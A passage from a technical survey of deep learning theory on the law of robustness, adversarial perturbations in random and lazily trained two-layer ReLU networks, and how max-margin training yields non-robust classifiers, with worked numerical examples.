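For an exact fit to n/2 positive and n/2 negative examples, the idea of the proof is as follows:

1. The average output on the positive inputs exceeds the average output on the negative inputs by 2.
2. Move every input a distance r towards the centre of the sphere. No output changes by more than Lr, so the difference is still at least 2 − 2Lr.
3. The moved inputs have length 1 − r. The positive and the negative ones come from the same distribution, so no function in the class can separate their averages by more than about 4G(1 − r).

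Hence 2 − 2Lr ≤ 4G(1 − r), apart from small random fluctuations.

Husain and Balle say that this resolves the conjecture for networks with bounded weights, but the inequality is less informative than it looks. Setting r = 0 shows that G must be at least 1/2 if any function in the class fits the labels. The best choice of r is then 1, which moves every input to the centre and gives L ≥ 1. The distance between the inputs already implies this limit. Once the theorem's constant is included, the lower bound on L for an exact fit never exceeds about 0.015.

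The bounded weights limit the network's ability to fit the data at all. With AV = 1, the path norm is at most √m. Fitting 10,000 random labels takes a path norm of about 50, and therefore about 2,500 units, whether or not the fit is smooth. The same objection applies to Husain and Balle's result for deep networks, from which they conclude that a smooth fit needs on the order of log n layers.

### The general law

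Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned the counting argument into a theorem about any class of functions with p parameters, including deep networks. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the average squared training error is at most σ² − η, then with high probability L is at least of order

(η/σ) √(nd/p)

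apart from logarithmic factors. For a two-layer network p is about dm, which gives √(n/m) again. The law would therefore require about nd parameters for a fit with bounded L.

A function with n(d + 1) parameters can fit n training inputs in d dimensions smoothly, for example by summing smooth bumps, one centred on each input. Training a small network to imitate a large one (distillation) does not avoid the lower bound, because the size of the large network reduces the bound only logarithmically.

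The theorem requires the weights to be at most polynomially large in n and d. Without a limit on the weights, no finite grid covers the class, and the number of parameters need not limit what the class can fit. For instance, the functions sin(wt) have a single parameter w but can give any labels to any number of suitably placed points. Bubeck and Sellke prove that the condition is necessary for three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers. With unbounded weights, such networks can fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant far below the law's lower bound. Their theorem left the original conjecture open because the conjecture allows two-layer networks to have weights of any size.

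The other main condition is isoperimetry. For every function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value differs from its average by t or more must be at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. The inputs may also come from a mixture of distributions with this property.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry condition. According to Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, the bound for arbitrary bounded inputs is of order η√(n/p). The same work shows that fitting this far below the noise level takes on the order of η²n parameters. With at least that many parameters, this weaker bound is at most of order 1. The law therefore places almost no constraint on networks that can fit the labels unless the inputs satisfy isoperimetry.

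Peter relaxes four conditions by allowing distributions with heavier tails, mixtures whose components concentrate to different degrees, several outputs, and inputs that form a Markov chain, where each input may depend on the one before. The rate √(nd/p) still holds in all four cases. With K outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of √K, unless the noise is independent of the input.

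He also gives explicit constants, although he did not try to optimise them. For normally distributed inputs and an exact fit to random ±1 labels, the basic bound is √(nd/Q)/512, where Q is at least 3.8p. With as many parameters as examples, this bound exceeds 1 only if d is above about a million. The theorem describes how L scales, but with these constants it gives no useful value for a network trained on small images.

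### Parameter counts for real images

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on adversarial training, but called the comparison highly speculative. On MNIST, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about 3 million. The law predicts nd parameters, where n is the number of training images and d is their dimension. The relevant dimension is probably well below the 784 pixels of each image. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between 0.9 and 9 million.

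For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke took the effective dimension to be about a hundredth of the number of pixels. This gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters for a smooth fit, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. However, a study they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at only about 40. Multiplying that by the number of images lowers the estimate to about 560 million parameters, which the largest of those networks already exceeded. They note that the scale of the data also affects the effective dimension, so neither figure is firm, and the conclusion depends on which is used.

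Robust memorisation, which means giving each training label to a whole neighbourhood of its input, leads to a related count. Bubeck and Sellke cite a 2019 proof by Gao and co-authors that any class able to do this for all labels and all sets of n well-separated inputs has VC dimension at least of order nd. The VC dimension of two-layer ReLU networks is about dm, up to a logarithm, so m must be at least of order n, whatever the size of the weights. This argument doesn't use isoperimetry, but it applies only to a class that can handle every such set of inputs, so a particular dataset may need fewer units.

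### Two layers with weights of any size

Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, claims a proof of the original conjecture for ReLU and other continuous piecewise linear activation functions, up to a logarithm. For an exact fit to random labels on a sphere with d ≥ 3, the bound is

L ≥ c √(n/(m ln(Cmnd)))

where c and C are constants. With n = 10,000 and d = m = 100, the logarithm reduces the bound by a factor of about 4.

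The difficulty is that pairs of units that cancel can have weights of any size without making the network steeper. Shmalo therefore first rewrites the network so that units that switch on or off along the same hyperplane become one unit:

f(x) = v·x + b + α_1 ReLU(u_1·x − t_1) + … + α_m ReLU(u_m·x − t_m)

Here every u_j has length 1 and no two units share a hyperplane. On a ball, |α_j| ≤ 2L then holds for every unit, a result Shmalo calls the rigidity lemma.

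The proof uses a point on the hyperplane of unit j that is on no other unit's hyperplane. Near this point only unit j switches, and the rest of the network is linear. Crossing the hyperplane in the direction u_j changes the slope by exactly α_j. Both slopes are between −L and L, so they differ by at most 2L. In the three-unit network from the first section, the α_j are 5, −2 and −1, and 2L is 10.

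A limit on L therefore limits the merged weights, however large the original weights were, so a finite grid again covers the class and the counting argument applies. On the sphere, the corresponding limit is |α_j|√(1 − t_j²) ≤ 2L. This limit fails on a circle, where each unit switches at only two points and other units can switch at the same points. The lemma also has no counterpart for smooth activation functions, because two almost identical units with huge opposite weights can add up to a function of moderate slope.

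The rigidity lemma also relates L to the path norm. Each |α_j| is the contribution of one merged unit, so together they add up to at most 2mL. Since random labels require a path norm of order √n, L must be at least of order √n/m (Shmalo bounds the linear term v·x in a similar way). This is weaker than the conjecture by a factor of √m. The path norm alone can't close this gap because, unlike the Lipschitz constant, it doesn't have to rise when the network is small. According to Bubeck and Sellke, a network can have the smallest possible width and path norm at the same time.

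A second version of the theorem replaces m with the number of distinct hyperplanes along which the function bends, provided there are at most n of them. Copying a unit therefore makes the network wider but does not lower the limit on L.

For the wide end of the range, Shmalo gives a construction with 2n units:

f(x) = sum over i of 4y_i [ReLU(x_i·x − 3/4) − ReLU(x_i·x − 1)]

If every pair of training inputs has an inner product between −1/8 and 1/8, this network fits all the labels and L is below 5 on the sphere. Each pair of units responds only within about 41 degrees of its own training input, and the inputs are at least 82 degrees apart, so these regions do not overlap. Since x_i·x is at most 1 on the sphere, the second ReLU in each pair is always zero, and n units would be enough. The construction is a gentler version of the one from 2020. It is still open whether two-layer ReLU networks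 much narrower than this can reach √(n/m).

Shmalo also trained networks on 192 random examples in 24 dimensions, with a penalty on the path norm to encourage smooth fits. He computed the gradient along the sphere at about 6,000 points and took its greatest length as the largest slope.

| Units m | Squared training error | Largest slope found | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.152 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
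| 96 | 0.136 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 0.128 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

With 16 times as many units, the conjectured limit fell by a factor of four, but the slope fell by only 14 per cent. One likely reason is the penalty, since the path norm needed to fit random labels does not fall with width.

The paper is a preprint dated July 2026, and Peter still cites it as one in later work. The rigidity lemma is short enough to check by hand, but the full proof is much longer, so the result should count as provisional until other specialists have examined it.

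### Average distance to the decision boundary

Rescaling the output changes L but no prediction, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces L with the average distance between an input and the decision boundary. The paper considers a finite class of N classifiers and treats ln N as the number of parameters p, which is roughly right after rounding the weights.

Suppose that p is at least n, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, and no classifier in the class has a population error below some positive value R*. Under mild regularity conditions and for large enough n, a classifier whose training error is below R* by η or more has an average distance to the boundary of at most order

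(1/η) √(p/(nd))

or 1/√d times a logarithmic factor in 1/η, whichever is larger. von Berg and colleagues conclude that a close fit with a large average distance needs on the order of nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance increased with network width and correlated with test performance.

Isoperimetry, however, directly restricts the average distance to the boundary. The signed distance, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it usually stays within about √(c/d) of its average. If the classifier gives each label to at least a quarter of the inputs, the signed distance is often positive and often negative, so its average must be close to zero. The average distance to the boundary is then at most about 4.5√(c/d), or 0.08 for d = 3,072 and c = 1, regardless of the number of parameters.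 A much larger average distance is possible only if the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same label, or if the inputs come from a mixture of separate clusters, a case that von Berg and colleagues say their framework can also cover.

### From width to robustness

Under the law, a narrow network cannot fit noisy labels smoothly. A wide network can, but it can also fit them without being smooth, so width alone does not make it robust. In the 2020 construction with n units, the output falls to zero at a distance of about 0.45 from each training input. Replacing 10 ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9) with 1,000 ReLU(x_i·x − 0.999) keeps the width and the perfect fit but reduces this distance to about 0.045. Training does not always produce the smoother fit either. Peter cites a 2023 analysis in which models with random hidden features stay non-robust however many parameters they have.

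The law also does not apply to networks that do not fit the noise. Suppose that the first input coordinate, x_1, is s = ±1 with equal chance, the other coordinates are small normal noise, and the label is s except that 10 per cent of labels are flipped at random. The function 0.8x_1 takes two ReLU units and has L = 0.8. It predicts s correctly for every input, and no perturbation smaller than 1 changes its prediction. Its average squared error is about 0.36, which is the noise level. L would have to be of order 0.6√(n/m) only if the network also fitted the flipped labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level can therefore avoid the need for a large network, and they cite experiments from 2020 that support early stopping in adversarial training.

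The Lipschitz constant L reflects only the steepest part of the function, so the law of robustness also does not show that a narrow network is easy to attack at most inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the training labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small.

The law concerns the fit to the training set, and a smooth fit may be useless on new inputs. With 10,000 random training inputs in 3,072 dimensions, Shmalo's construction almost certainly applies. The resulting function has a margin of 1 on every training example, and no perturbation on the sphere smaller than 0.2 changes any of these predictions. But its output is zero on practically every new input. Other functions with L = 5 do little better on this sphere, since their outputs on new inputs usually stay within about 0.09 of a constant. In the example with flipped labels, by contrast, the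 inputs form two separate clusters, so a smooth function can take a different value on each.

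## Random networks and networks that stay near their initial weights

The law of robustness concerns which smooth fits exist, whereas training starts from random weights and produces one particular network. Bounds based on distance from initialisation are smallest when the weights stay close to their initial values. In that case, the trained network keeps much of the random network's response to perturbations.

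### Why a random network is easy to fool

Suppose each hidden weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and each output weight is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. The hidden weight vectors then have length about 1. For an input x of length 1, each w_j·x has standard deviation 1/√d. About half of the units are on, so the average of ReLU(w_j·x)² is 1/(2d). The output is the sum of the m values ReLU(w_j·x), each multiplied by its output weight, so it is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√(2d).

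The gradient at x is the sum of a_j w_j over the units that are on. These vectors have length about 1/√m and unrelated directions, so the squared length of their sum is about (m/2) × (1/m) = 1/2. The gradient's length is therefore about 0.71 in any dimension.

With d = 10,000, a typical output is about 0.007. The gradient has length 0.71, so moving the input 0.007/0.71 = 0.01 along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks the output, brings the output to zero. This step is 1 per cent of the input's length, and a step of 2 per cent is enough in about 95 per cent of cases. The output is so small because a network without biases satisfies f(x) = gradient · x, and in 10,000 dimensions a nearly random gradient is almost perpendicular to x.

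This calculation assumes that the gradient hardly changes during the step. A step of 0.01 in a fixed direction perpendicular to x rotates the input by about 0.01 radians. A random hyperplane separates two inputs with probability equal to the angle between them divided by π, so about 0.3 per cent of the units switch on or off. Together they change the gradient by a vector of length about 0.06, or 8 per cent of the gradient's length. But the attacker's direction depends on the weights, so a proof has to bound the change for all short steps at once.

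### Theorems for random weights

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves such a result for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. With two layers, m must grow with d, but more slowly. For any fixed input x, moving along the gradient a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1. Random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other when m is much smaller than d, so their contributions to the gradient cannot cancel. The gradient stays above a minimum length as long as enough units stay on, and few units can switch off within such a short distance.

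The result implies that for most inputs from any distribution, a small perturbation can flip the sign of the network's output. This holds even if a robust classifier exists for that distribution, so the weakness comes from the network rather than the data. But an untrained network is wrong on about half of all inputs, so the theorem concerns only the stability of its outputs.

Daniely and Schacham also attacked trained networks, which their theorem does not cover. These networks had 100 units in each hidden layer and classified MNIST digits as odd or even. Each image x had norm ‖x‖ = 28, so ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units.

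Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the theorem to networks wider than the input dimension d and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. They regard this as support for the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions. For ReLU networks, the result requires a width at least of order d ln² d and at most about exp(d^0.24). The problem remains open for widths close to d or exponential in d.

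The theorem also requires d/ln d to be at least a constant times ln⁴ m. For d = 10,000, d/ln d is about 1,090. If all constants are 1, the smallest allowed width m is about 850,000, and ln⁴ m is already about 35,000 at that width. So unless the constants are favourable, the theorem does not cover the example above, and the evidence for that example is the direct calculation. For smooth activation functions, d only has to exceed a multiple of ln m.

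The attack doesn't have to depend on the input. Bubeck and colleagues point out that their ReLU proof also works with the sum of a_j w_j over all units, whether they are on or off. In the example, the output changes at a rate of about 0.5 along this direction instead of 0.71, so the perturbation must be about 1.4 times as long.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result under weaker conditions on the width and the activation function. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers convolutional ones.

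### The slope in different norms

These theorems use the gradient near one input. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined the Lipschitz constant of random networks over all inputs, up to a constant factor. They use larger initial weights. In the scaling above, their results for wide two-layer networks are:

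| Norm of the perturbation | Order of L | Order of L for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| p-norm with p below 2 | 1 | 1 |
| l2 | 1 | 1 |
| p-norm with p above 2 | d^(1/2 − 1/p) | 10 for p = 4 |
| l-infinity | √d | 100 |

In the worked example, the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to about 56. Changing every coordinate by 0.000125 therefore brings a typical output to zero. A typical input coordinate is 0.01, so the relative change is again about 1 per cent.

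For l2 and l-infinity perturbations, the gradient at a single input is of the same order as L. The radius γ/L is therefore pessimistic only by a constant factor, and its small size reflects a real weakness. For l1 perturbations, the relevant slope is the largest entry of the gradient. At a typical input this is of order √(ln d/d), or 0.03 for d = 10,000, whereas L is of order 1, so a certificate based on L would be far too pessimistic.

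The path norm of these random networks is about √m, but their l2 Lipschitz constant stays of order 1 as the width m grows. Small adversarial perturbations can change their predictions because their outputs are small compared with their gradients. Training could make them more robust by enlarging the margins.

### Training close to the start

In a wide network, small movements of many weight vectors add up to a large change in the output. If the movements are so small that few units switch on or off, the network is almost a linear function of its weights:

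f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + the sum of a_j (w_j − w_j^0)·x over the units that were on at the start

Here f_0 is the initial network. When the weights stay near their initial values, called the lazy or neural tangent kernel regime, training resembles fitting a linear model with fixed features. Theorists have used this resemblance to prove that gradient descent reaches low training loss and low test error.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) defines lazy training as keeping each hidden weight vector within C_0/√m of its starting point, where the constant C_0 does not depend on the width m or the input dimension d. The output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. The initial hidden weights have variance 1 instead of 1/d, which multiplies outputs and gradients by √d but leaves distances to the decision boundary unchanged.

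These networks have a good generalisation bound at any width. The path norm of the distance from initialisation, D, is at most m × (1/√m) × (C_0/√m) = C_0. The output weights and the starting point do not depend on the data, so the contraction lemma applies to each unit separately and gives a complexity of at most C_0B/√n. The main term of the margin theorem is then 2C_0B/(γ√n).

Yet Wang and colleagues prove that no network in this class is robust. For any fixed input of length 1, with high probability over the initial weights, moving the input by a single gradient step of order 1/√d flips the prediction of every network in the class. So for any distribution on the unit sphere, all of these networks have a robust error of at least 0.9 at a radius of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

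The proof compares the output, which training can change by at most C_0, with the initial gradient, which has length about √(d/2). The movement of the weights itself changes the gradient by at most C_0. Units that switch on or off change it further, but a unit can switch only if |w_j^0·x| was at most C_0/√m, which holds for about 2.5 per cent of units when C_0 = 10 and there are 100,000 units. In high dimension, most of the random gradient therefore remains after training.

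A network with d = 10,000 and C_0 = 20 can have both low test error and poor robustness. Suppose a unit vector u satisfies u·x = y/2 for every input x with label y. Now suppose we shift each w_j by 20/√m, along u if a_j is positive and against u if a_j is negative. Half of the units are on, so this adds 10 u·x = 5y to the output. The initial output has a standard deviation of only 0.71, so the test error is practically zero. With γ = 2.5 and 50,000 examples, the generalisation bound is about 10 per cent, however wide the network is.

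The gradient of this network has length about 71 and is almost entirely random. The decision boundary is about 5/71 = 0.07 away from a typical input, compared with 0.5 for the linear classifier u·x. A perturbation of size 0.1 can therefore make the network misclassify nearly every input. This shows that a network can stay close to its initial weights and have low test error, but still have almost no robustness.

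The theorem covers every network in the class, so changing the training method, even to adversarial training, does not help. The result also extends to any network made by multiplying all the hidden weights of such a network by the same positive factor, since this changes no prediction. Gao and co-authors proved in 2019 that adversarial training of wide networks gets close to the best robust training loss available near the initial weights. They assumed that this best loss is low. Wang and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be false, though the two papers differ in details such as the activation function.

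### How close is too close?

The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width meets both conditions unless d is at least about 3 million. For MNIST images, which have d = 784 pixels, the lower limit is nearly 9 million units.

Wang and colleagues tested much smaller networks, with 1,000 to 100,000 units, on the MNIST digits 0 and 1. They resized the images to between 25 and 784 pixels and stopped training if any weight vector left the allowed region. All the networks had test error below 1 per cent. The perturbation needed to flip a prediction, relative to the length of the image, fell roughly as 1/√d, as the theorem predicts. This relative perturbation was larger for larger C_0.

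They then trained networks of 1,000 units adversarially, with C_0 = 10. Robust accuracy dropped sharply at a radius of about 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-size images of length 1. In a third test, they fixed the radius at 0.2 and varied the limit on the weights. Robust accuracy was zero for tight limits, but once the limit passed about 25/√m, training produced networks that withstood every attack in the test. However, withstanding these attacks does not certify that a network is robust, and telling 0 from 1 is an easy task.

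The earlier example indicates how far the weights have to move. The learned part of the gradient has length C_0/2 and the random part has length √(d/2), so they are equal when C_0 = √(2d). For d = 784 this threshold is about 40, the same order of magnitude as the value of 25 in the experiment. For d = 10,000 the threshold is about 141, and the distance to the boundary in the example rises from 0.07 to 0.35.

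Even then, in a network with a million hidden units, each weight vector has moved by only 0.14, compared with a length of 100. A network can therefore leave the class that Wang and colleagues define, and become much more robust, while every weight vector moves by less than 1% of its length. The deciding factor is whether C_0 is small compared with √d.

### Data in a low-dimensional subspace

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace with d − ℓ dimensions. Gradient descent changes each hidden weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value however long training lasts. Training can move the rest of the vector any distance.

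Real images approximately satisfy the assumption. A 153-dimensional subspace captures 95 per cent of the variance of MNIST, whose images have 784 dimensions, and a 216-dimensional subspace does the same for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072.

With initial variance 1/d and fixed output weights ±1/√m, let k be the number of units that are on at an input in the subspace. Melamed and colleagues prove that the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has length at least

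√(kℓ/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half of the units are on and ℓ = 631, as in the MNIST figures, this is about 0.45. A perturbation in these directions moves the image away from the data of both classes, so it gives no reason to change the label.

A large gradient at one point does not prove that a small perturbation changes the prediction, so they also construct one. Its direction is the sum of a_j w_j over all units, restricted to the part perpendicular to the subspace, and is the same for every input apart from its sign. Its length is at most

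11.4 |f(x)| (m/k′) √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of units that are on and have output weights of the opposite sign to the prediction. This theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d). With the MNIST figures, only networks with up to three hidden units qualify. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a technical limitation of the proof, and the bound on the gradient does not need it.

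To compare the perturbation with the input, they estimate how large the margins become. The logistic loss is so flat at large margins that training practically stops once the smallest margin reaches about ln² d. For inputs of length √d, the perturbation is therefore small relative to the input when the dimension is very high. But when d = 10,000, ln² d is about 85 and √d is 100, so the estimate is of little use.

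### Smaller initial weights and l2 regularisation

Melamed and colleagues prove that two changes to training shrink the random part of the gradient, which is perpendicular to the subspace. One is to start with smaller weights. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, this part has length at most β√(2kℓ/m). Choosing β = 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d lowers this bound to at most 1/√d.

Their theorem bounds the gradient only at a given input, but the spectral norm bounds the effect of a whole perturbation. The vector of output weights has length 1, so a perturbation v perpendicular to the subspace changes the output by at most ‖v‖ times the spectral norm of the untrained part of W. This norm is about β(√m + √ℓ). For d = m = 10,000, it is at most about 2 with standard initial weights and 0.014 with the smaller ones. If an input of length 100 is classified with a margin of 1, such a perturbation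 therefore can't change its class if it is shorter than 0.5 with the standard weights, or about 70 with the smaller ones.

The other change is l2 regularisation, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared hidden weights to the loss. With step size η, each step multiplies the untrained part of the weights by 1 − ηλ, so reaching the same limit of 1/√d on the gradient takes about ln(√(2d))/(ηλ) steps. For d = 10,000, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that is about 500,000 steps.

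Regularisation of this kind moves weights away from their initial values in directions where the data have no component. With 1,000 hidden units and the MNIST figures, completely removing the untrained part raises D to at least 28. Distance-based bounds therefore get worse while the network becomes more robust to perturbations in those directions. The three-unit network with one huge unused weight K, in the section on certificates, is an extreme case of the same conflict.

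Neither change protects against perturbations within the subspace. Melamed and colleagues attacked three-layer networks trained on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance to the decision boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the subspace, but left it almost unchanged for attacks within the subspace.

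### Networks that train far from the start

The theorems of Daniely and Schacham, Bubeck and colleagues, and Dirksen and colleagues require all the weights to be random. Training makes the weights depend on the data, so theorems about random weights cannot explain adversarial examples in trained networks, as Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Wang and colleagues cover trained networks, but only while every hidden weight vector stays within C_0/√m of its random initial value. Melamed and colleagues allow the weights to move further, but need them to be random in the directions perpendicular to the data.

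None of these results applies to a network whose weights have moved far in every direction, and such a network may or may not be robust. Frei and colleagues prove non-robustness for some networks outside the lazy regime by analysing the solutions that training approaches rather than the initial weights.

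## Networks trained until they fit the data

Frei and colleagues rely on a theorem about what happens to a network's weights when training continues long after the network has classified every training example correctly. The theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

### The maximum-margin theorem

The logistic loss of an example with margin q is ln(1 + e^(−q)), which falls as q grows but never reaches zero. A network that already classifies every example correctly can therefore still lower its loss by increasing the margins. Multiplying all the weights and biases of a two-layer ReLU network by c > 1 multiplies its output by c², which increases the margins without changing any prediction. The predictions therefore depend only on the direction of the vector of weights and biases.

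Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out where this direction goes. Suppose the average training loss falls below (ln 2)/n at some point. Every margin must then be positive, because a single example with a margin of zero or less would contribute at least (ln 2)/n to the average. (Frei and colleagues give the limit as 1/n because they take logarithms to base 2.) From then on, the loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a first-order stationary point of this problem:

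minimise half the sum of the squared weights and biases, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

At such a point, the weights satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the usual first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. If b_j is the bias of unit j, there are numbers λ_i ≥ 0 such that

w_j = a_j (λ_1 y_1 s_1j x_1 + … + λ_n y_n s_nj x_n)

b_j = a_j (λ_1 y_1 s_1j + … + λ_n y_n s_nj)

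Here s_ij is 1 if unit j is on at x_i, 0 if it is off, and between 0 and 1 if the unit's input is exactly zero. The number λ_i is zero unless example i has a margin of exactly 1. Each hidden weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs.

As with the Frobenius product, rescaling the units can bring half the sum of squares down to the path norm. Without biases, solving this problem therefore means finding the smallest path norm that fits the data with margin 1, which also makes the path-norm bound smallest. However, *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a stationary point is always the minimum for linear classifiers but need not be for ReLU networks, and that after a finite time training satisfies the conditions only approximately.

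How long the approach takes is a separate matter. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a very small case, with one input coordinate and two training points, −1 and +1, labelled with their own signs. The network is

f(x) = ReLU(w_1 x + b_1) − ReLU(w_2 x + b_2)

Here the limit is as robust as possible, with the decision boundary at 0. The boundary also approaches 0 under ordinary gradient descent, but for almost all starting weights its distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. With w_1 = 1, b_1 = 0, w_2 = −1, b_2 = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the boundary starts at 0.25 and is at about 0.02 after a million steps. It takes more than 300 billion steps to reach 0.01. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, although in this example a million steps bring the boundary's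 distance from the data to within about 2 per cent of the best possible.

### Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that solving the maximum-margin problem can produce a non-robust ReLU network, even though for a linear classifier it puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point.

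They assume that the n training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If q is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, the theorem requires

n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(q + 1))

Let c be the share of examples with the rarer label. For every stationary point, at any width, there is then a single vector

z = η (y_1 x_1 + … + y_n x_n), of length at most of order √(d/(c²n))

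that works against every training example. Subtracting z from a positive example, or adding it to a negative one, flips the prediction and gives it a margin of at least 1 on the wrong side.

The best possible radius is of order √d, since the inputs are at most 2√d apart. Vardi and colleagues construct a network that achieves this. Like the 2020 construction for random labels, it has one unit, with a threshold, for each training example. If the inner product of any two different inputs is at most rd in absolute value, for some r below 1, flipping a prediction takes a perturbation longer than (1 − r)√d/4.

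If the inner products stay below a constant and n is proportional to d, the adversarial perturbation has constant length. For inputs drawn at random from the sphere, the theorem covers about √d/ln d examples, and the perturbation's length is of order d^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor.

The theorem covers perturbations of the training examples, not new inputs, and requires the training set to be smaller than the input dimension. A second version allows larger training sets if only a limited number of examples have the smallest margin. In experiments with many more examples than dimensions, the same perturbation still flipped almost all the labels, and changing the network's width did not change how long the perturbation had to be.

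### Clustered data

Frei and colleagues remove both restrictions by making the cluster means nearly perpendicular instead of the examples. There are k means μ_1, …, μ_k, each of length √d. An input is a randomly chosen mean plus normal noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate, and all inputs from one cluster have the same label. With q now the largest absolute inner product between two means, they assume

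k (q + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10

Roughly, this means that an input's inner products with examples from all the other clusters sum to at most a tenth of its inner product with an example from its own cluster.

The first result concerns test error. If n ≥ k ln² d, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every stationary point has test error at most ε. The theorem also needs δ ≥ 3d^(1 − ln d), and n must be no larger than any of

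√(δ/3) e^(d/32), (√δ/3) d^((ln d)/4) and (ε/4) d^((ln d)/2)

These upper limits grow faster than any power of d. They exist because, in an exponentially large sample, some examples would land near the mean of a cluster with the other label and act as label noise. The lower limit is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, since no method can do well on clusters missing from its training sample.

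The theorem does not depend on the network's width, so a network with far more weights than examples still generalises. Uniform convergence over all networks of that width could not give this result. The theorem can because it covers only the networks that gradient flow approaches, on a stated family of distributions. Gastpar and colleagues recommend this kind of statement for overparameterised networks.

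The second result concerns robustness. Let c be the share of clusters with the rarer label. Under the same conditions, there is a vector

z = η (y_1 μ_1 + … + y_k μ_k), of length at most of order √(d/(c²k))

such that moving a new input x to x − yz flips the prediction with probability at least 1 − ε. The same z works for almost all inputs and for every network that gradient flow could approach. Experimenters had already observed both effects in trained networks, as universal perturbations (one perturbation that fools a network on many inputs) and transferable ones (one that fools many networks).

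Yet for every width of at least k, some two-layer ReLU network classifies almost all inputs correctly and flips its predictions only under perturbations longer than √d/8. Under the law of robustness, a network needs many units to fit noisy labels smoothly. Here the labels have no noise and the number of units is unlimited, but training still produces a fragile network.

The rate √(d/(c²k)) comes from the stationarity conditions, which make each hidden weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. The inner product of two inputs is about d if they belong to the same cluster and small otherwise, so a cluster's examples need a total coefficient of about 1/d in the network's response to give that cluster a margin of 1. Frei and colleagues prove that these totals have the same order for all clusters. Shifting a positive input by −z moves it towards every negative mean by η, and each negative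 cluster then lowers the output by about ηd × 1/d = η. There are at least ck negative clusters, so η of order 1/(ck) is enough to flip the prediction. The means are nearly perpendicular, so z has length of about η√(kd), which is √(d/(c²k)).

The trained network is therefore sensitive to all k directions at once, much like a linear classifier. If σ = 1/√d, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example also has low test error, but flipping its prediction takes a perturbation of order √d.

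### Three networks with the same margins

An idealised example shows how this conflicts with the path-norm bound. It has d = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000 perpendicular means of length 1,000, half of them with each label. With σ = 0.001, the assumption on the means allows up to 1,777 clusters, so the example satisfies it, and the generalisation theorem requires about 191,000 training examples. The noise is so small that the calculations below treat every input as equal to its cluster's mean.

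Three networks have an output of exactly y at every mean:

- **Averaged:** two units, one for each label. The first computes ReLU(u·x), where u is the sum of the positive means divided by d. The second does the same for the negative means, and the output is the first minus the second.
- **One unit per mean:** the sum of y_j ReLU(μ_j·x/d).
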